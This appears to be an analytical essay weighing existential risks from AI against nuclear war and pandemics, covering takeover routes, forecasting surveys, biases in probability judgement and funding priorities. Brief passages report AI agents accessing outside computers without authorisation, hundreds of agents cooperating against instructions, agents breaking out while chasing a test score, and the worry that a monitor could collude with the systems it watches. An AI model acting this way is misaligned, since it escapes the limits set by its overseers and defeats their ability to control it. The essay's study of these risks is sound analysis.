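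The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND had studied the wrong problem. Its response, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

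The example shows that control can require far less killing than extinction does, but not that control lasts. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, whereas the Observatory has to assume that nobody could defeat the AI. RAND's first condition for extinction still applies, since an AI in full control would have to want people dead, or at least not care whether they lived. But humanity would lose its future even if the AI only kept control forever.

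### Losing influence without a disaster

Humanity might lose control without any attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of how, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which they earn mostly by doing work that companies need.

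The argument is that AI first becomes a cheaper substitute for human workers in nearly every task. Firms that keep people in charge then lose out to firms that don't. As wages shrink, consumers lose influence. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits rather than from workers, so they have less reason to listen to voters. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but rich AI companies could use their money to shape politics and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food.

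The case for this route is almost entirely argument. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how much people depend on being needed, because we have never seen what happens when they aren't. There is data on the first step, but it doesn't show AI replacing people in general. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that labour-market projections suggest work will move between occupations rather than disappear. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that the share of American income going to workers has fallen by about 19% since 1960, but most of the fall came before modern AI, and the paper attributes it to globalisation, earlier automation and the rise of a few dominant firms. The reported fall also seems to contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who call the share remarkably stable, though they use a different data series.

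The closest real example may be countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their labour. It claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of the milder outcome, in which people live fairly well but have little say. Norway is rich in oil too, but remains a democracy, so the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country has before the money arrives.

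Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, describe only feedback that makes things worse. People in these scenarios barely resist, whereas people in the past have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and changed their course. People also react to what they expect to happen, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widespread fear of losing influence could therefore provoke a revolt long before the loss was complete.

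Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they say that those who resist the pressure will eventually be replaced by those who don't. The disagreement is therefore about whether competition would defeat organised opposition, which neither side has measured. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can slow down despite competition, but OpenAI was reacting to a sudden embarrassment rather than a slow decline. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which could also do damage, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe.

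Permanence is even harder to establish than replacement. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment if people can realistically take them back. We could watch people lose influence for thirty years and might still not know whether the loss was permanent.

### Power in few hands, and war to prevent it

AI might also concentrate power in a small group of people. *The Agentic Economy* describes spending on AI as large and concentrated, and suggests that this could give a few organisations more power to coordinate economic activity. *Embodied AI* (2025) considers robots that could do all physical work. Employers who no longer needed workers would have less reason to respond to them, and the owners of the robots might gain enough power to help stage a coup.

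The argument's first step has some evidence, since research has linked industrial robots to lower employment. The coup is speculation, because no group has yet used AI to take over a state, and a company can control most of a market without controlling the police, the courts or the army. For the result to be existential, as Grey and Segerie describe it, the regime would also have to be stable and impossible to remove.

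The prospect of superhuman AI could start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to build it risks war, defeat by a rival, and losing control of the AI itself. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight now. States can count a rival's missiles but can't measure its AI capabilities in the same way, so both sides could believe they would win.

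There is some evidence of the attitudes this route depends on. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would let one country disarm another's nuclear forces, because countermeasures could defeat even a superhuman system. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear alone might make leaders quicker to strike in a crisis. That is plausible, given the false alarms of the Cold War, but no state has yet attacked another over AI.

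### The same evidence, read two ways

| Route | Observed harm | Demonstrated capability | Untested step to existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | No known AI-enabled pandemic | Little or no measured benefit to novices in 2025; a developer's report of more help for skilled groups in 2026 | Making and releasing a pathogen that reaches everyone |
| Cyberattack | Break-ins at several organisations | Taking over undefended simulated networks | Beating defenders and causing a collapse that lasts |
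| Takeover by misaligned AI | Unauthorised access to outside computers | Hundreds of agents acting together against instructions | Gaining power that people can't take back |
| Gradual loss of influence | No clear case | AI doing some work that people used to do | Institutions that ignore people permanently |
| Concentration of power | Concentrated investment, with disputed effects | No AI-enabled seizure of a state | A regime that nobody can remove |
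| Preventive war | None | Not needed, since fear of a rival's AI could be enough | An attack over AI, and a war from which humanity can't recover |

A sceptic can say that no case comes close to extinction. The best experiment on biological misuse found no significant benefit from AI. The most impressive hacking happened on undefended networks, and the agents that broke out were pursuing a test score. The slower routes rest on predictions about society, and confident predictions of that kind have often been wrong. On this reading, nearly everything that matters is in the last column of the table, which lists only things that have never happened.

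A worried reader can say that the other columns were once speculative too. Within a single year, AI systems took over whole simulated networks, attacked real organisations without permission and worked together in the hundreds, while a leading developer gave one of its own models its most serious cyber rating. The reassuring biology trial used models that are already old. Waiting to act until someone has observed the last step of a route would be too late, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards.

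Both readers describe the evidence correctly, but how far it should change their estimates depends on which steps they doubted beforehand. Suppose a route has a 4% chance and consists of four steps, each about 45% likely once the earlier ones have happened. Observing the first step then raises the chance of the whole route to about 9%. But someone who had already given the first step a 95% chance, and mostly doubted the later ones, should move only from 4% to 4.2%. The discoveries of 2026 should therefore worry people who thought AI would never be capable or disobedient enough to be dangerous. People who always expected capable, disobedient AI but thought it would be stopped have much less reason to change their estimates.

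## Can the probabilities be estimated and compared?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so any estimate of an AI route's probability relies on judgement. Psychologists have tested for half a century how well people judge the probability of events that can happen in several ways, with problems about marbles, broken-down cars and hospital patients. They have found systematic errors, some of which would make the total probability for a list of AI routes too low and others too high.

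### Seven tries at a red marble

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman described three of the bets in 1974. In the two longer bets, the player draws a marble several times and puts it back after each draw.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
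|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the 48% bet to the 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% bet, so they chose the worse bet both times. They seem to have started from the chance for one draw, 90% or 10%, and adjusted it too little. The third bet has the same arithmetic as the seven possible ways to an intelligence explosion in the 2011 draft. Someone who thinks about five AI routes at 4% each may feel that the total is only a little above 4%, but it is 18.5% if the routes are independent. The same habit makes a chain of steps that must all happen look too likely. Six steps at 61% each sound fairly likely together, but the probabilities multiply to 5%, the same total as Carlsmith's first estimate.

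Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often made a more basic mistake. They rated "A or B" as less likely than one of them alone, which can't be right. Their answers looked like averages. If A has a 10% chance and B has a 2% chance, averaging gives 6%, but the chance of "A or B" can't be below 10%. Someone who judged AI risk this way would become less worried after hearing about another, less likely route.

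### Cars that won't start

A list can also mislead people by leaving things out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". People who saw it put 7.8% of failures under the last branch.

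Another group saw the diagram with three of the named branches missing. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, though their figure rose by only about half as much as it should have. People also gave the same problems a higher total percentage when the diagram split them into two branches.

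Someone who studies a list of five AI routes may therefore give too little weight to unlisted routes. The same applies to a list of ways to survive, such as the four in Cappelen and colleagues' model. An AI expert might notice more of the gaps than a beginner, as the mechanics did, but the mechanics had repaired many cars, and AI experts have no comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

### Totals that grow when somebody splits them

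Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. They asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised the total from 32% to 53%.

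Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others were given a list that also named appendicitis and two infections. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. In the second group, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69%, and the estimate for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

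In a second test, 52 experienced physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| He dies in hospital | 14% |
| He leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should total 100%. When there were only two outcomes, the total was about right. Medical students gave the same man a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. People therefore give too much weight to possibilities that the question spells out and too little to those it leaves vague, rather than simply exaggerating whatever they are asked about.

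An analyst who estimates AI routes one at a time and combines the estimates may get the same kind of inflation. If each 4% were too high by the same factor as the physicians' estimates, the true figures would be about 2.4%, and the total for five independent routes would be 11.6% instead of 18.5%. Nobody knows whether the factor would be the same for AI. Reluctance to write down very small numbers may also inflate the total. Someone who never gives an estimate below 1% will get a total of at least 63% from a hundred independent routes, however far-fetched they are.

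Detail can also make catastrophe look less likely. Support theory predicts that spelling out the alternatives to an outcome lowers its judged probability. A reader who has just read five detailed ways for AI to destroy civilisation may therefore give catastrophe a higher probability than one who has just read five detailed ways for humanity to survive, even if both know the same facts.

Some routes are also easier to imagine than others. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, partly because some deaths are more memorable or get more attention. Telling people to avoid the bias didn't help. Films have made robot uprisings and nuclear war easy to picture, but hardly anyone has a vivid picture of a gradual loss of influence.

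### When small numbers make the total feel smaller

Lists of routes usually give a probability for each one, and this seems to reverse the effect of the detail. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told all 390 participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single type of flea, another read about seven types, and a third read about the seven types along with a probability for each, such as 8%, which together added up to 58%.

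The people who saw the small probabilities judged the infection less likely. Knowing about several causes without seeing the numbers did not have this effect. In other experiments, adding an unlikely cause lowered people's impression of the total probability even when it raised the true total. Karmarkar and Kupor think that each low number makes people think of reasons the event won't happen, and that people then combine these thoughts in a way that resembles averaging.

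The direction of the error for AI therefore depends on how people meet the list.

| What the person does | Likely error in the total |
|---|---|
| Starts from the chance of one route and adjusts | Too low |
| Uses a list with routes missing | Too low |
| Reads a small probability beside every route | Too low |
| Estimates each route separately and adds the answers | Too high |

These errors won't reliably cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and a person may make only one of them. Asking for the total directly as well as route by route can expose some mistakes. Someone who gives each of five routes 4% and then puts the total at 2% or 30% has contradicted himself, since the total must lie between 4% and 20%. A total of 8% could result from averaging or from a sensible belief that the routes share causes, so the estimator would have to say which.

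### Weak arguments that spoil strong ones

People also average arguments. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments on whether weak arguments make a strong one more persuasive. In one, a politician argued for a new railway line. Some people read only that the trip would be half an hour shorter. Others also read that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. The table gives average support for three proposals on a scale from 1 to 5.

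| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | Not tested |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 | Not tested |
| Yearly health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

In the remaining experiment, about a cultural centre, support instead rose from 3.88 to 4.22 when Obermaier and Koch added three arguments they had meant to be weak. They think readers found these arguments too good to lower support.

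A reader who rejects a strong argument about AI because it appears among thirty weak ones may be making this mistake. By Bayes' theorem, an argument that slightly favours a conclusion should slightly raise the conclusion's probability, unless the speaker's use of it suggests they had nothing better. But the experiments measured persuasion on topics that mattered little to the participants, and the weak arguments always came first, so the results don't show how AI researchers weigh arguments they have studied for years. They are still a reason not to judge a list of arguments by whether it frightens or bores an audience.

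### Three dangers in one table

Some people have nevertheless estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics together. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks over the next hundred years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

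| Who estimated | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% |

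The tournament figures are medians. Ord also gave natural pandemics 0.01%, a thousandth of his figure for AI, which he limited to "unaligned" AI.

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause extinction. Dividing their medians gives a rough estimate that one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. People could therefore use the same forecasts but set different priorities, depending on whether they want to prevent mass death or extinction.

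The experts put AI first on both measures, but each danger's figure came from specialists in that danger, so the 3% for AI and the 0.55% for nuclear war come from different people. Specialists may also be unusually worried about the danger they chose to study. The superforecasters' rows are better for comparing dangers because the same people judged all of them. Their medians also don't show the inflation that the physicians' did. Their three catastrophe figures add up to about 6.9%, below the 9.05% they gave for a catastrophe from any cause.

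Ord warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be from 3.3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from 1.1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so even his own ranking of the two is uncertain. His range for nuclear war, 0.03% to 0.3%, stays well below the one for AI. In a 2024 talk about what had changed since the book, he thought the nuclear risk had grown, and that some developments had raised the risks from AI and pandemics while others had lowered them, but he did not replace his table of estimates.

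Marani and colleagues' curve implies a 22% chance per century of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza. These figures are all consistent with that estimate, because such an epidemic could kill 100 million people and still fall far short of a tenth of humanity.

### How the forecasters have done so far

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, though nobody will be able to score the forecasts for 2100 for a long time. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters and the experts on those shorter-term questions and found them about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

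The result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of nearly four on that one question. It has much less bearing on extinction, because someone who misjudges how soon AI will solve hard problems can still be right that people will keep it under control. The participants who made the best short-term forecasts were as worried about the long term as the rest. We therefore can't use accuracy so far to judge whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth.

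The institute also studied why people disagree by bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for weeks of reading and discussion. At the end, the worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, the figures were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how soon things could go wrong.

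Newer forecasts are more about when AGI will arrive than what it will do. The institute surveyed a panel of experts in spring 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, assuming it happens before 2100, was 2050. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite a median of 2032 from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The definitions differ, so the gap between the dates may exaggerate the disagreement.

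If AGI arrives earlier, there is more time for disaster before 2100, but the extra time alone doesn't change the risk much. If AGI had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, arrival in 2050 would give a risk of 4.9% by 2100, and arrival in 2032 would give 6.6%. The date matters more if an early arrival leaves too little time to prepare.

The way a question is asked can matter far more than any of this. The institute asked college-educated members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and their median was below one in a million. We can't tell which answer was closer to what people believed. People asked for a percentage tend to write numbers like 1 or 5, and those who have just read about freak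 accidents tend to give tiny ones. Forecasters are more used to small probabilities, but nobody has a natural feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million.

If a question's format raised or lowered the estimate for every danger by the same factor, the dangers' ranking would not change. This is another reason to prefer comparisons in which the same people answered the same kind of question about each danger.

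### Surveys of researchers and language models

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers and asked them for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some gave very high probabilities. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

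Another group of researchers estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely to come from loss of control than from all AI causes combined, since loss of control is only one of them. The two groups may have differed by chance, but support theory also predicts higher estimates when a question names a specific cause.

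Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of AI research or engineering. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since a person can think the risk is 2%, find that worrying, and still think that estimates of 50% are too high.

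Field found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that users can switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The less worried respondents knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from Field's own fellowship programme.

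In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13.2% at the most expensive. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates.

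The models learned from much of the same writing, including earlier surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Their average is therefore a less reliable measure of informed opinion than an average from 241 independent experts, which would have a standard error of only 0.3 percentage points. Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and warns that AI systems may be giving the impression of a consensus that people don't share. The study also used a single English prompt, and the models' developers had influenced the answers through training.

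The 10% figure adds little to what we already knew from the people whose writing the models were trained on. The price effect is harder to explain as repetition of published figures. It could mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but price is an imperfect guide to capability, and more expensive models may also have been trained differently.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

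The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base decisions on probabilities of extinction from AI. They considered estimating these probabilities from past cases, from theory and from personal judgement. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it has hit before. They argued that extinction from AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so only personal judgement is left, and writing it as a percentage makes it look more precise than it is.

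A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem, because the usual tests barely penalize errors about rare events. A common method scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Giving 1% to an event with a true chance of 0.1% raises the average penalty by 0.00008, while giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 50% raises it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A superforecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many AI estimates are too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

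They also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts what people may build owes them reasons they could accept, and that a guess informed people reasonably reject is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or small.

The surveys support much of this criticism. Changing the question format can change answers by a factor of more than ten thousand, and people who had discussed AI for weeks still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. But the criticism applies just as much to estimates of extinction from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, since neither has ever caused human extinction. Anyone who rejects the AI figures for this reason has to reject the extinction figures in the other columns too. That leaves the record of smaller disasters, which gives stronger evidence of danger from nuclear war and pandemics than from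 AI, but can't be used to measure the chance that either would end humanity.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that many decisions don't need a precise number. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction from AI is above 0.2%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that, so a government doesn't have to decide which group is right. If a much more costly measure were worthwhile only above 2%, the government would have to choose between the two estimates, and either choice would be a guess.

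Growiec and Prettner make the same reply in more detail, using an economic model. They ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction after AI takes over the economy, given the enormous wealth that well-behaved AI could bring. The planner would pay a lot even if the risk were low, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. They report that this holds under a wide range of assumptions. An exception is if extra wealth can make people better off without limit. The possible gains can then outweigh the chance of extinction, though the planner would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

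This answers the complaint that nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or 10%. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the risk could be one in a million, because the planner still needs some reason to believe the risk isn't negligible. The model also assumes that an AI takeover would be irreversible and that companies or governments have strong reasons to let AI make decisions. A critic who rejects those assumptions won't accept its conclusion about spending. The model also doesn't rank AI against other dangers, because a planner who would spend heavily to avoid a small chance of extinction from AI would do the same for an engineered plague.

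### One pandemic under two headings

A comparison also needs a rule for classifying disasters with more than one cause. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus that kills most of humanity. One analyst might count this as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list a preventive war over AGI as a route to AI catastrophe, but if such a war turned nuclear, it would also be a nuclear war.

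RAND's 2024 assessment for the American government described AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. It compared the dangers mainly in words and did not give AI a single overall probability. It judged that the overall risk of global catastrophe had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe without a pandemic, a 2% chance of a pandemic that somebody could start only with AI's help, and a 1% chance of a pandemic that doesn't involve AI. If at most one of these can happen, the total chance of catastrophe is 5%.

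| Where the AI-assisted pandemic goes | AI | Pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Under pandemics | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Under both | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Under neither | 2% | 1% | 3% |

AI comes first under one rule and pandemics under another, although the dangers are the same. The third row counts the shared case twice, which can happen when a reader adds figures from two reports that both include it. The last row leaves the case out, which happens if AI specialists and biologists each leave it to the other.

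Published estimates differ in which catastrophes they attribute to AI. Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, so an obedient system that helps a terrorist make a virus would fall under his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated the chance of "future AI advances" causing the outcome, which would include that case. Adding the survey's 5% to Ord's 3.3% would therefore count AI-assisted pandemics twice.

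It also isn't always clear whether AI was a cause. A group that asks a chatbot a few questions might have succeeded without it. A fair test is whether the pandemic would have happened anyway, but usually nobody can know this about a single case. Across many cases, an analyst can estimate AI's share. If AI multiplied the chance of an engineered pandemic by 1.4, about 29% of the resulting chance (0.4/1.4) would be due to AI. The 1.4 is Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task. Even if it applied to whole pandemics, its range is so wide that AI's share could be anything from nothing to 62%.

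Counting the shared case under both headings is correct when estimating how much removing one source of danger would lower the risk. In the example, removing every danger from AI would lower the risk by four percentage points, and preventing every engineered pandemic would lower it by three. Doing both would lower it by only five points, because both figures include the two points from AI-assisted pandemics.

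## What the comparison implies for priorities

Even if everyone agreed that AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, the next $100 million wouldn't necessarily do more good if it went to reducing the danger from AI. A funder needs to know how much of each danger the money would remove. That depends on what anyone can do about the danger and on how much people already spend on it. People usually pay for the cheapest useful measures first, so additional money tends to achieve less.

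Suppose, with invented figures, that danger A has a 10% chance of happening this century, danger B has a 2% chance, and both would be equally bad. Governments have already spent billions on preventing A, so another $100 million would lower its probability only to 9.99%. Hardly anyone works on B, so the same sum would lower its probability to 1.9%. The money should go to B because it would remove ten times as much risk there, even though A is five times as likely.

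If each further $100 million reduces B by half as much as the previous $100 million, the fifth reduces it by only about 0.006 percentage points, and A becomes the better choice. A funder with $500 million would then do best to spend $400 million on reducing B and $100 million on reducing A.

Probability still matters, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. A danger may also be neglected because nobody knows what would help. This is a serious worry about AI, since researchers can't test a safety method on systems that don't exist yet.

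The funder also has to decide how bad each outcome is. Going by the superforecasters' medians, a funder who cares only about extinction would value preventing one AI catastrophe as much as preventing nine or ten nuclear ones, because a nuclear catastrophe is much less likely to end in extinction.

### What people spend now

Spending on the three dangers is hard to compare. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Supporters of deterrence would say this money helps prevent war, while the campaign believes it funds the danger. Far less is spent on work that nearly everyone would call safety. The US Congress provided about $2.6 billion in the 2024 budget year for programmes to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.

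Defence Online (2026) reports about £1 billion in funding for the British government's pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, and that international funding was about $10 billion a year short.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The total has grown since then, and in 2023 the British government alone committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Company spending is harder to count because work that makes a model follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell.

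These figures cover different years, countries and purposes, so the ratios between them mean little. They do suggest that AI safety has received the least money, which is a reason to fund it next if the money can pay for useful work.

### Closing one route or all of them

The best use of the money also depends on whether the AI routes share a premise. The table shows the effect of closing the five routes one at a time, with each route starting at 4%.

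| Routes closed | Total if the routes are independent | Total if all need a condition with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 5.0% |
| One | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| Two | 11.5% | 5.0% |
| Three | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Four | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Five | 0% | 0% |

If the routes are independent, closing each one removes between three and four percentage points of risk, so closing a single route is worthwhile but leaves most of the danger. If they all need the same unlikely condition, closing four of the five removes only a fifth of the risk, because any route left open will probably lead to disaster once the condition holds. Halving the chance of the condition would remove half the risk.

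Some conditions shared by several routes to catastrophe are much harder to change than others. Preventing AI from becoming very powerful means giving up whatever very powerful AI could do for medicine and science. If the shared condition is instead that governments can't regulate AI companies, a competent regulator could lower the risk from several routes with far less sacrifice.

### Remedies that open another route

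A measure that closes one route can widen another. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a tension between controlling AI more tightly and distributing it more widely. Tighter control, such as limiting who can use the best models, is meant to guard against terrorists, but with wider access, journalists, legislators and ordinary citizens could use strong AI to watch for a few people trying to seize power.

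In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that does limited damage. The American government panics and, to stop terrorists, restricts new models to AI companies and national security work. The restriction then helps to cause a war, as rumours spread about what the hidden systems can do, China begins its own secret programme, and one side eventually strikes while it thinks it is ahead.

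Suppose such a restriction halves the risk from the misuse route, from 4% to 2%. With no side effects, the total risk from five independent routes falls from 18.5% to 16.8%. If the restriction also raises the chance of a preventive war from 4% to 6%, the total returns to 18.5%.

Barak prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so he would concentrate on getting good tools to defenders. He is less sure that defenders will have the advantage with biological weapons, and sees a model's refusal to answer questions about them as a way to allow time for better defences. He thinks a pause in AI development might help safety research catch up, but could also protect the leading companies from competition, and that intrusive inspections could themselves concentrate power.

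Barak would keep powerful models publicly available and use other AI systems to detect misuse. This requires monitors that don't collude with the systems they watch. He argues that today's models misread their instructions or cheat at their tasks, but don't secretly pursue unrelated goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description, but hundreds of them cooperated, so a monitor might join in too. Barak has ties to OpenAI, which sells access to its models, though he writes that his opinions are his own.

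### Preventing accidents or using them

Cappelen and colleagues see a conflict between preventing AI accidents and winning a ban on dangerous research. In their example, an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They suggest "accident leveraging", which means trying to use an accident or near miss to win a ban. This strategy may favour laws that make companies pay for damage afterwards over licences that keep unsafe products off the market, since licences prevent more of the accidents that could lead to a ban.

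They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. One accident might barely change the chance of a ban, and preventing it avoids the direct harm. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept the rules weak in the hope of an accident would use the victims as a mere means to protect others. A regulator who didn't intend an accident couldn't count on one bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to end humanity. She adds that some dangers build up without useful warnings, as when banks ran down their reserves for years and still looked sound.

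Much of the conflict disappears if campaigns use near misses. In the 2030 example, a public report that an AI had nearly destroyed a city might frighten voters even if nobody died. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also followed incidents with no known deaths, though pauses at one company are far less than a worldwide ban.

The arithmetic can still seem to favour the accident. Suppose that destroying a city of 100,000 people would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would lower the chance of extinction by five percentage points. The accident would then lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 4 million lives, or 40 times the city's population. Few people would accept this trade, partly because the deaths would be certain and both percentages are guesses.

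### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

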